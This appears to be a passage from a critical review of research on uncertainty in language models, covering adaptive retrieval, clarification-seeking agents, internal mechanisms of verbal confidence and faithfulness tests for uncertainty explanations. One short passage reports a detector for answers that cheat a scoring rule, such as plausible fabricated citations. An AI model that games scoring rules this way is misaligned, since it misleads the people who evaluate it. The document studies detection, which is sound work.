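The published average for models is 0.899, but the figures for the four datasets average 0.889. The reported gains over a random ranking are 3.7%, 5.5% and 3.7%. These are hard to interpret because NDCG is high even for bad rankings. For example, three scores with AUROCs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a DCG of 1.54 in the right order and 1.44 in reverse, so the reversed ranking still has an NDCG of 0.94. On a scale from the worst ranking to the perfect one, a random ranking of scores is 59% of the way up and the ranking by profile is 80%. For models, the random ranking is at 48% and the ranking by profile is at 63%.

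The method therefore does better than chance, but few developers choose at random. A developer could take the largest model, or the score that did best on earlier tasks, and Guo and colleagues didn't test either rule. The developer could also mark 150 answers and measure each score directly. The profiles need no marked answers from the new task, but they require four generations per chain. As with Taparia and colleagues' components, swapping two source names would not change the results, so the gains don't show that the labels are right.

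### Searching when a score is low

Many systems already use unexplained scores to decide when to search for documents and add them to the question. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared 35 ways of making this decision, including 27 uncertainty scores, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. For each score, they trained a simple classifier that used it to decide whether to search.

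| Share of replies containing the right answer | Never search | Always search | Best uncertainty score | Searches per question with that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.512 | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.28 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.384 | 0.98 |
| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.99 |
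| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.99 |

On TriviaQA, searching for every question lowered accuracy, probably because irrelevant passages misled the model on questions it could already answer. Searching for only 28% of the questions gave higher accuracy than searching for all or none of them. On the last three datasets, whose questions require combining several facts, the system searched almost every time and so saved very few searches.

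The gains over always searching are small. On Natural Questions the difference is 8 questions out of 500, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues picked the best score separately for each dataset, which inflates the result. They report 1.3 to 2.0 model calls per question, compared with 1 for always searching. These counts match one call for the first answer plus one after each search, so they appear to leave out the repeated samples that some of the scores are computed from. More complex systems that search several times did better on some of the harder questions. For example, DRAGIN reached 0.456 on 2WikiMultiHopQA with 5.8 model calls and 2.9 searches per question.

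Dhole (2025) found in *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* that scores based on the similarity of repeated answers nearly halved the number of searches made for long answers, with a slight loss of accuracy. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) avoids repeated sampling by applying a threshold to the token probabilities of a first answer. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) includes a control that runs searches for the same number of questions, chosen at random, to test whether a score selects the right questions or merely reduces the number of searches.

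These systems can improve accuracy or reduce searching without identifying the source, so an unexplained score can still be useful. But they would also search when the question is ambiguous. If a user asks when a film was released without naming a country, a page of release dates doesn't show which country they meant. Searching can also add doubt. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that retrieved passages may contradict one another or the answer, and that standard uncertainty scores may not rise when this happens.

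### Asking when the request is unclear

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can identify ambiguous questions when told to look for them, but rarely ask for clarification when given the same questions to answer. A system therefore needs a rule for when to ask. *CLAIM* (2026) combines an entropy threshold of 0.45, the same for all datasets, with a language model's judgment of whether the question is complete. If the two disagree, another model decides.

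*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) comes close to comparing a source label with a single score. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, such as searching an online shop and choosing a product. At every step, Matsnev's agent reports its confidence in the next action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request is. If the second number is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. One baseline agent reports only its confidence, and another also keeps its earlier confidence reports in memory.

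The agents worked on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. Averaged over five models, using the separate number raised the F1 score for asking at the right time by about 0.28 over the first baseline and 0.21 over the second. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of questions asked about incomplete requests, and recall, the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question.) This took no extra model calls. Results varied greatly between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked a question for about 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 for about 11%.

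Asking questions at better times didn't raise the overall success rate. Across these two benchmarks and three standard ones, agents completed 28.6% of tasks with the first baseline, 27.8% with the second and 27.0% with the separate number. Matsnev found that the agent often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. But with about 2,500 runs per method, the 1.6-point difference could be due to chance, and the three standard benchmarks contain no deliberate ambiguity that a question could resolve.

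The baseline agents could ask, but no rule required them to when their confidence was low. The gain in F1 may therefore come partly from having a rule, regardless of which number triggers it. A comparison with an agent that had to ask whenever its single confidence score fell below a threshold would have shown how much the separate number contributes.

### Choosing between remedies

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a customer service agent that chooses between asking the user and checking records or rules (*Clarify the User or Verify the World?*). They analyzed 19,022 steps on a benchmark of customer service tasks and found that 89% of the missing information was in the records and rules, while the other 11% had to come from the user.

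The method applies the split by Hou and colleagues to actions instead of answers. A model proposes five readings of what the user wants and estimates how likely each possible next action is under each reading. If the readings lead to different actions, with a mutual information between reading and action above 0.25, the agent asks the user. Otherwise, if the average entropy within the readings is above 0.20, it checks the records. If both values are at or below their thresholds, it acts.

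| Agent | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special procedure | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Can only ask the user | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Can only check | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Chooses by following a prompt | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| Chooses by the two uncertainty parts | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

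The diagnosis gave the best average with the fewest steps. But its advantage over a simple prompt was 2.4 points, or about 5 of the 165 test tasks. The wording of the questions mattered more, since success fell to 22.5% without special training for the small model that writes them. The step counts also exclude the calls that produce the five readings at each decision. The same test included the method from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), which asks the user only when a reply should reduce uncertainty about the goal. It completed 22.9% of tasks in 23.6 steps.

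Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, tested how models choose among three remedies for uncertainty: searching for documents, asking the user and reasoning step by step. They labeled most sources of uncertainty by finding what restored the right answer. They labeled a rewritten question ambiguous if a model failed on it but succeeded after a clarification, and lacking documents if the model succeeded with all the documents but failed when some were missing. If the model failed even with all the documents, they labeled the source as limited ability.

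The benchmark has 650 questions: 250 for ambiguity, 250 for missing documents and 150 for limited ability. Always choosing ambiguity would be right 38% of the time. Llama 3 70B identified the source in 41% of cases, GPT-4o in 49% and Qwen 2.5 72B, the best model, in 55%. Most models chose ambiguity too often. For example, if a user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the document provided is about London, a model might respond, "Did you mean London?" GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of those with missing documents. These shares are approximate, because they imply a somewhat lower accuracy than the reported 49%.

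Liu and colleagues improved the diagnosis by first having the model write the question it would need answered. If that question has one factual answer, the system searches for it. If several answers would fit, the system puts the question to the user. GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy rose to 61%, and the quality of its final answers rose from 0.676 to 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other five models improved on both measures. The method adds at least one generation per diagnosis, with up to three diagnoses per question for a majority vote.

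A simpler change produced much of this gain. Adding three worked examples to the original prompt raised GPT-4o's answer quality to 0.732, and the full method with the same examples reached 0.752. The full method without examples also changed which remedy GPT-4o chose more often. It recognised 62% of the questions with missing documents but only 36% of the ambiguous ones, so some of the improvement may come from searching more often. Liu and colleagues didn't include a comparison with a system that always searched, which would have measured this effect.

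None of these experiments compares using a diagnosed source with using a plain threshold on one score, given the same available remedies and number of calls. Nan and colleagues did not make this comparison either, and their procedure needs twelve model calls before any remedy begins. For decoding noise and output variability, the experiments don't test whether the matched remedy works better than another.

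### Sorting 100 errors

Suppose a developer collects 100 low-confidence answers that her test marked wrong. Fifty come from knowledge gaps, 30 from ambiguous questions and 10 from decoding noise. The other 10 are valid answers missing from the answer key. Assume that each of the first three causes has a remedy that fixes 60% of its errors and no others, and that correcting the key resolves all of the last 10.

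| Plan | Searches | Questions to users | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search every time | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Ask every time | 0 | 100 | 18 |
| Search and ask every time | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| Sort the errors correctly and match the remedies | 50 | 30 | 64 |

If the developer sees only the low scores, she might add a search tool and settle 30 cases. Sorting the scores by source lets her settle more than 60 and keeps her from training the model to avoid 10 correct answers.

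The comparison with using every remedy is closer. She can make sampling less random for all questions by changing one setting, which raises the third plan's total from 48 to 54. The remaining difference is the 10 cases in which the key was wrong. Correct sorting settles no other extra cases, but it avoids 50 searches and 70 pointless questions to users. Its value therefore depends largely on how slow the searches are and how much the questions annoy people.

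A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. For the 80 errors from knowledge gaps and ambiguity, if the labels are right for a share r of each group, the matched remedies repair 48r errors. That exceeds the 30 repaired by searching every time only if r is above 62.5%. The highest accuracy that Liu and colleagues report, with three possible sources, is 63%. A bias towards labelling errors as ambiguity reduces the number of repairs further when knowledge gaps are common. GPT-4o originally labelled 19% of knowledge gaps and 76% of ambiguous questions correctly. At those rates, the system would repair about 19 errors, 6 from knowledge gaps and 14 from ambiguity (the parts don't add up because of rounding), and would ask users many needless questions.

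The unexplained score directs the developer to the doubtful answers, and she can sort 100 errors by reading them herself, without an automatic diagnosis. An automatic diagnosis is more useful after deployment, when the system must decide whether to search for information or ask the user for clarification before anyone has read the question.

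## Where confidence is computed inside the model

Anyone with access to a model's weights can record the computation behind a confidence score and then alter parts of it, which makes it possible to study the model's confidence without relying on its answers. The internal experiments described here use open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, mostly on questions with short, factual answers.

### Reading and changing activations

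A language model is a stack of layers, 62 of them in Google's Gemma 3 27B. For every token in the text, the model keeps a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers called activations. Each layer adds to the hidden state using attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform what is already in the token's own hidden state. A token's hidden state never depends on later tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probability that each token comes next.

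A probe can show that hidden states contain information about confidence, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change those states.

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a hidden state. To make a list for confidence, researchers average the hidden states from confident answers and subtract the average of those from doubtful answers. If adding this list raises the stated confidence, the hidden state at that point influences the rating. Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Ablation replaces a hidden state, or one component's contribution to it, with an average over many questions, which removes whatever was specific to the current question.

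### A signal just after the answer

A model might assess its answer only when asked to rate its confidence, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve the assessment later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions.

Their prompt gave Gemma a question and the answer it had produced earlier, followed by a line break, instructions to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" with a colon. Because the line break comes before the instructions, any confidence signal in its hidden state must have formed without information about the request for a rating.

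For the steering experiment, the team compared 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" with 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected confidence rather than accuracy. Adding the difference at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the earlier colon where Gemma starts to produce its answer.

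In the patching experiment, the team hid the answer from Gemma by replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. High confidence ratings fell to the lowest phrase. The team then restored the original hidden state at a single token in a single layer. Restoring it at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none.

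The restored state might have carried the answer itself, and later layers could have recomputed the confidence from it. To check this, the team swapped line-break states between different questions. Putting a state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. These changes were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence. Since the text of the question and answer stayed the same, the swapped state must have carried the level of confidence.

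The last experiment traced how confidence information moves through the model by preventing some tokens from attending to others. It used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed at the peak |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | About 10% |
| Final colon reading the token after the line break (control) | About 10% |
| Final colon reading the line break | About 21% |
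| Line break reading the answer | About 20% |

Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so Gemma apparently doesn't assess the answer afresh when it gives the rating. The line break's attention to the answer mattered in layers 22 to 28, and the colon's attention to the line break mattered later, in layers 30 to 36. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

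With the original prompt, blocking the direct connection from the line break to the colon had no effect. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the two, and information can probably reach the colon through them instead. Blocking the connections from the line break to all later tokens changed 20% of the ratings.

These effects are all partial. Kumaran and colleagues reply that the corrupted answer still affects every other token and layer, so restoring one state can't undo all of the damage. They regard retrieval as the main mechanism but not the only one. This is reasonable, but it also means single-point interventions can't measure how much of the confidence passes through the line break.

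Another objection is that steering may push a model into states that never occur naturally. The team measured how similar the altered states were to the originals. At the lower of two steering strengths, the similarity was within the usual range between different questions. At the higher strength it was 0.992, slightly below that range's lower limit of 0.998. Equally large changes at the next token had no effect, which is a stronger reply to the objection.

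The main results held for Qwen 2.5 7B and, in Gemma, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They held only partly for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping the line break worked, but ablating it made no difference. Probes found confidence information throughout the written reasoning, strongest at its end, so the model probably had another copy to use.

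### What the signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether stated confidence simply repeats the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of the tokens' log-probabilities (the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, and the values for the first and last tokens) together accounted for 10.0% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding the line break's activations at layer 40 accounted for a further 38.0%, bringing the total to 48%.

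The 38.0% figure depends on how the probe is fitted. In another analysis, with a different penalty against overfitting, the line break's activations alone explained about 75% of the variance. The comparison is also between thousands of activations and only six numbers, which all describe tokens that Gemma wrote and don't measure how much probability went to other answers. The result is good evidence that stated confidence reflects more than the probability of the chosen words. It is weaker evidence for the team's further suggestion that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question, because the signal could also reflect the probability of other answers.

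Despite the additional information, Gemma's stated confidence was worse than the average log-probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

These experiments also don't explain any particular rating. They sorted questions by how confident Gemma was, not by the reason for its confidence, so a direction built from them would mix ambiguity with knowledge gaps. For a more informative test, researchers could use the matched questions in *Why Don't You Know?* to build one direction from ambiguous questions and another from knowledge gaps, then check whether the directions differ and whether each affects the rating separately.

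### Whether models act on their confidence

A confidence signal is more useful if it guides a model's decisions as well as the confidence it reports. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence guides decisions by letting models decline to answer. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice and measured each model's confidence in its chosen option. Then they asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

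Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of other factors, such as question difficulty and topic. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than they were at separating right from wrong answers. When told to abstain below a given confidence level, the models adjusted their behaviour as that level changed. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the findings describe models that abstain more often.

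To test whether confidence affects abstention, the team steered Gemma's confidence. Raising it reduced abstention, and lowering it increased abstention. This result is less surprising because the steering direction included a tendency to abstain as well as a lack of confidence. The team built the direction by ranking questions by the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability of abstaining, then comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom. The average probability of the best answer was 0.64 in the top group and 0.29 in the bottom group, while the average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the top group and 0.27 in the bottom group. A direction built from the first round, where abstaining wasn't an option, would separate the two better. The team used the second round because they wanted the form that confidence takes when the model is deciding whether to abstain.

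In another follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the signal at the line break helps a model catch its mistakes. They had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge whether each answer was correct, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma judged 98% of its correct answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

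Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence was a better predictor, at 0.74, and a probe at the line break reached 0.96. The hidden state therefore contained much more information about the coming verdict than the stated number did. This helps predict Gemma's behaviour, but a user would care more about whether the answer is right, and Gemma's verdict was often wrong.

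The same team also tried to predict whether Gemma's new answer would be right when it changed a wrong one. This comes closer to identifying a source of uncertainty, because an error that Gemma can correct without new information comes from failing to use knowledge it had, while one it can't correct may come from missing knowledge. Token probabilities and stated confidence didn't help predict the outcome (AUROC 0.475), while the probe reached 0.614. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the signal encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix an error. An AUROC of 0.614 supports a weak version of that claim, since the probe would wrongly rank an answer that Gemma couldn't correct above one that it could almost four times in ten.

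### Components that inflate the stated number

Models often overstate their confidence, and explaining how they compute it might help to correct this. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the team made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place.

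The researchers measured confidence just before the model wrote its rating, as the average logit of six high numbers (70 to 99) minus that of six low ones (0 to 30). They then kept the cases in which inserting the correct answer sharply lowered this measure, meaning the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

An attribution method estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. Two to three thousand connections, under 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce 70% of the difference. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the confidence measure. Most of the important components were MLP blocks and attention heads in the middle and later layers, and many of the same components appeared on three question sets.

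Attribution alone would have overstated the role of several early MLP blocks in Llama. These blocks ranked among the top ten, but switching off any one of them had no effect on the confidence measure. Zhao and colleagues conclude that they relay information without causing the overconfidence.

The team then altered the ten highest-ranked components whenever the models rated an answer. They assessed the result using ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better for both.

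| Results on PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unchanged | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen, steered at strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama, steered at strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama, components set to an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

The improvement is large and extends to the whole dataset, not just the cases used to find the components. In a brief check on Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced the ECE from 0.647 to 0.068. But a constant score can also be well calibrated. A model that is right on 20% of questions and always reports 20% confidence has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Llama's figures with averaged components are close to these, and averaging removes information about the individual question. Steering at strength 0.5 gave a worse ECE but a better Brier score, which suggests that it preserved more of the difference in confidence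 between right and wrong answers.

It is also uncertain whether the components specifically produce overconfidence. The model found its own answer likely, while the correct answer in these cases was one it had not given and may never have learned. Components that favour the model's own answer may therefore be computing a reasonable confidence from faulty knowledge. Weakening them would lower confidence generally, which improves calibration in any model whose ratings are far too high. Mapping the stated numbers to observed success rates would also lower the ECE, so the internal method would be more valuable if it improved the ranking of answers too.

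Zhao and colleagues studied the last token before the model writes its numerical rating. Their results are compatible with those for Gemma. A model could form an assessment after the answer and then inflate it when converting it to a number, but this is only a hypothesis because the two projects used different models.

### Directions for four kinds of doubt

None of these experiments separates one reason for doubt from another. *U-Space* tries to separate them using four directions in the hidden states, for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. It builds these directions from vocabulary, without any answers marked right or wrong.

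They relied on the Jacobian lens, a technique from Gurnee and colleagues (2026) for translating between hidden states and words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many ordinary texts to estimate how a small change in a middle layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. If J is the average table and w is the list of numbers that the model uses to compute a word's logit from the final hidden state, the word's direction in the middle layer is

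g = Jᵀw

Moving a hidden state in this direction should, on average, make the model more likely to produce the word.

The researchers built the four directions from 61 published expressions of uncertainty and 348 words that convey certainty. A separate language model sorted both lists into the four categories. "Unclear" and "puzzling" went to ambiguity, "unknown" and "unexplained" to incompleteness, "contradictory" and "inconsistent" to conflicting evidence, and "doubtful" and "dubious" to general uncertainty. For each category, the researchers averaged the directions of the uncertainty expressions and subtracted the average direction of the certainty words. They then adjusted the four resulting directions to be at right angles to one another.

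To read a token, the software measures how far its hidden state points along each direction. It rescales the four values so that their squares add up to 1, then converts each rescaled value a into a positive reading:

s = log(1 + e²ᵃ)

The combined reading is the square root of the sum of the four squared readings. It is 2.63 for a hidden state that points equally towards all four categories, 2.44 for one that points only towards ambiguity, and 0.63 for one that points equally away from all four.

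The rescaling removes information about how strongly the hidden state represents doubt. Weak and strong signals of ambiguity get the same reading if the proportions match. The researchers also express the four readings as shares of their sum, but these aren't shares of the model's total doubt. The ambiguity share is just 51% even when the hidden state points only towards ambiguity.

### How well the readings predict errors

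The researchers calculate an overall uncertainty score by multiplying the combined reading at the marker that ends the model's written reasoning by the average token entropy of that reasoning. They tested the score on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering trivia, olympiad mathematics and graduate-level subjects. Longer reasoning tends to accompany wrong answers, so the table compares only outputs of similar length.

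| AUROC for predicting errors | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Average token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Combined reading | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Combined reading × token entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The product had the highest AUROC for every model, even compared with methods not shown here. It beat the best of those methods by about 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.05 for Magistral. It needs no extra run of the model, whereas generating the ten samples for semantic entropy took at least 55 seconds per question on Gemma.

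The results were less consistent without the control for length. The product still had the best average, 0.711, compared with 0.686 for length alone. But for Magistral it scored 0.657, below the 0.678 for length alone. A developer who doesn't care why a score works could reasonably prefer the simpler length score for that model.

Supervised probes can also do better if the developer has labeled answers from the task where the probe will be used. On Gemma, linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.810 on the benchmarks they were trained on, compared with 0.732 for the product without length control. The same probes averaged 0.649 on other benchmarks. Vocabulary directions avoid this problem because the developer doesn't fit them to any benchmark.

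The readings capture more than the number of uncertain words in the reasoning. Counting those words gave length-controlled AUROCs of only 0.521 to 0.586. The product still reached 0.686 on the 77% of Gemma's outputs whose reasoning contained none of them.

### Whether the category names are right

The benchmark results show how well the score predicts errors, but they don't test whether the names are right. The same limit applies to Taparia and colleagues' measurements of the components.

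The best evidence for the names comes from a small experiment on Qwen3.5, which used twelve pairs of prompts for each category. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. The ambiguous version continues "It was loaded to three quarters of capacity", and the clear version specifies the morning van. Neither prompt contains a word such as "ambiguous".

The researchers averaged the differences between the hidden states for each category and used the lens to find the closest words. For ambiguity, "ambiguous" ranked second and "ambiguity" fifth among 248,320 tokens. For conflicting evidence, the closest words included "controversial" and "contentious". For missing information, they were mostly expressions of inability, such as "cannot", in several languages. Random directions produced weaker matches and no meaningful words. Qwen3.5 therefore seems to represent a prompt's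 ambiguity in a form connected to the word "ambiguous".

The categories still overlap. The directions from the prompt pairs for ambiguity, conflicting evidence and incompleteness had cosine similarities between 0.51 and 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The vocabulary directions look more distinct partly because the researchers set them at right angles. The researchers don't claim that the four categories are complete.

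A reading can also reflect what a sentence is about instead of the model's doubt about it. When asked whether Hamlet was left-handed, Qwen3.5 replied that Shakespeare never specifies this, and the tokens in that part of the reply had high readings for incompleteness. The play lacks this information, but the model may be quite certain of that. The same problem would arise if a model confidently told a doctor that the evidence on a drug was contradictory.

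The researchers describe a similar limit when they used their technique to build a direction that detects answers that cheat on a scoring rule. The direction worked well on answers that read as absurd or insincere. It worked worst on cheating in ordinary-looking text, such as plausible fabricated citations. They conclude that the direction doesn't reveal an intention to cheat.

Steering provides some causal evidence. When the researchers added one of the four directions to Qwen3.5's hidden states for a simple question, the model could become hesitant in its answer. Adding the ambiguity direction during 50 tokens of its reasoning made it lose confidence at that point. The researchers show individual examples at increasing steering strengths, but don't report how often steering produces the intended kind of doubt.

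The examples show that the directions can influence what the model writes. But each direction is built with the lens to make certain words more likely, and here those words express doubt, so we should expect some hesitation. Adding a direction also can't show that an ambiguous question normally causes doubt through that direction. Subtracting it would be more informative. If the ambiguity direction makes the model hesitate over the two vans, subtracting it should reduce the hesitation, but subtracting the direction for conflicting evidence should not.

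The category names also need to be tested on new questions whose sources of uncertainty are known. Naming the van should lower the ambiguity reading, and supplying a missing price should lower the incompleteness reading. The researchers already have prompt pairs of this kind, but they used them to find words that match average differences and did not count how often the readings identify the right category. Without that count, a developer can use the score to find doubtful answers but has little reason to rely on the category when choosing a remedy.

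## Written explanations of uncertainty and tests of their faithfulness

Readings from hidden states give at most a category of doubt, such as ambiguity or conflicting evidence. A written explanation can also identify which detail is unclear or which documents disagree, although it may identify the wrong ones.

### Words that lower confidence

In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji (2022) looked for the words in a text that reduce a model's confidence. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In one example, a model classified a text as positive with 69% confidence. Deleting both "dreadful" and "hard", which pointed towards the negative category, raised its confidence to 93%.

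The simplest method deletes one word at a time and gives word i the score

Sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

where f is the probability of the predicted category. If deleting "dreadful" on its own raised that probability from 0.69 to 0.80, the word would score −0.11. Chen and colleagues call the words with the most negative scores "uncertain words". A slower method, Sampling Shapley, averages each word's effect over 200 random selections of the other words, so it can detect words that matter only in combination.

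The team tried both methods on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. Deleting the five or ten most uncertain words raised the average confidence. Many uncertain words were evidence for the opposite category, such as "bad" in a review the model classified as positive. Others were negations, such as "not".

The rise in confidence is weak evidence for the explanations, because the methods select words whose deletion tends to raise confidence. Chen and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues (2018), who found that confidence can rise as words are removed, even when the remaining text gives little indication of the right category. Deleting random words as a control would have shown how much of the rise comes from removing words in general.

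The test with people has a similar weakness. Online workers saw the words that most supported a category and guessed the category. They then saw the uncertain words and guessed whether deleting them would raise the confidence. They did better on the second question in nine of twelve comparisons, but its right answer was probably almost always yes.

### How CLUE explains conflicting evidence

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that explains in sentences why a model is unsure of a verdict. The model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. For example, the claim might be that vitamin D prevents colds, and the evidence might be one trial that found fewer colds and another that found no difference.

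CLUE first computes the entropy over the three verdicts. If the model gives "supports" and "refutes" 45% each and "neutral" 10%, the entropy is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.10 (log 3).

CLUE then looks for linked stretches of text, called spans. An attention head assigns weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. From the heads in the last layer, CLUE takes the one that matters most to the verdict and treats its weights as links between tokens in the claim and the evidence. An algorithm groups strongly linked tokens, and neighbouring tokens in a group form a span. In the vitamin D example, this might pair "prevents colds" in the claim with "no difference" in a trial. Each pair gets an importance score from the average weight of its links.

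GPT-4o, a separate language model, then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE prompts the original model with the three most important pairs, instructing it to give its verdict and explain how each pair affects its confidence.

A second version of CLUE uses the same prompt but also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weights on all tokens outside the selected spans by 0.01, then rescales the weights. To choose these heads, the team switched off each head in turn on 300 examples and kept the ones that changed the entropy most, which links them to the model's uncertainty. But the spans come from a head that matters to the verdict, so they may not be the text that makes the model unsure.

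Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs of spans by hand and found an incomplete or unclear span in 35 of them, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 129 of the pairs correctly, and 13 of the 21 wrong labels appeared in the final explanations. Many explanations also left out supplied pairs. With steering, Qwen 2.5 14B's explanations mentioned 44% of the supplied pairs on HealthVer, a set of health claims, and 28% on DRUID, a set of claims closer to everyday fact-checking.

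### Inserting a word to test faithfulness

Sun and colleagues tested whether explanations report what influenced the model. They inserted a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and measured how much the entropy changed. They then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should mention the word more often when it changes the entropy a lot than when it has little effect.

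The faithfulness score is the correlation between the size of the change and whether the explanation mentions the word:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(m(1 − m))

M₁ is the average change in entropy for inserted words that the explanations mention, and M₀ is the average for those they don't. The standard deviation of all the changes is s, and m is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. A score of 0 means mentions have no relation to the size of the change. If the explanations mention half the words, and those words change the entropy by 0.2 standard deviations more on average than the others, the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

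The team made 12 insertions in each of 600 examples per dataset. As a baseline, they prompted the model to pick the three most influential pairs itself and explain its uncertainty.

| Faithfulness score | Plain prompting | CLUE, prompt only | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo 2 13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma 2 9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
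| DRUID, Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo 2 13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma 2 9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

Plain prompting scored between −0.028 and −0.130, so its explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that mattered less. CLUE scored higher in every case, but its highest score was 0.102. At that score, whether a word is mentioned accounts for about 1% of the variation in the entropy changes.

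Sun and colleagues interpret each 0.01 of the score as about one percentage point in how often explanations mention an influential word. A score of 0.102 could then mean that explanations mention 55% of the more influential half of the words and 45% of the other half. But this conversion holds only if explanations mention about half of all inserted words, which seems unlikely for random adjectives and adverbs. If they mention only 5%, the same score corresponds to about 7% of the more influential half and 3% of the other half.

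The published significance tests treat all 7,200 insertions per dataset as independent, although each set of 12 shares one claim and its evidence. If each set counted as a single observation, the three scores near 0.1 would still be significant at the 5% level, but the score of 0.033 would not.

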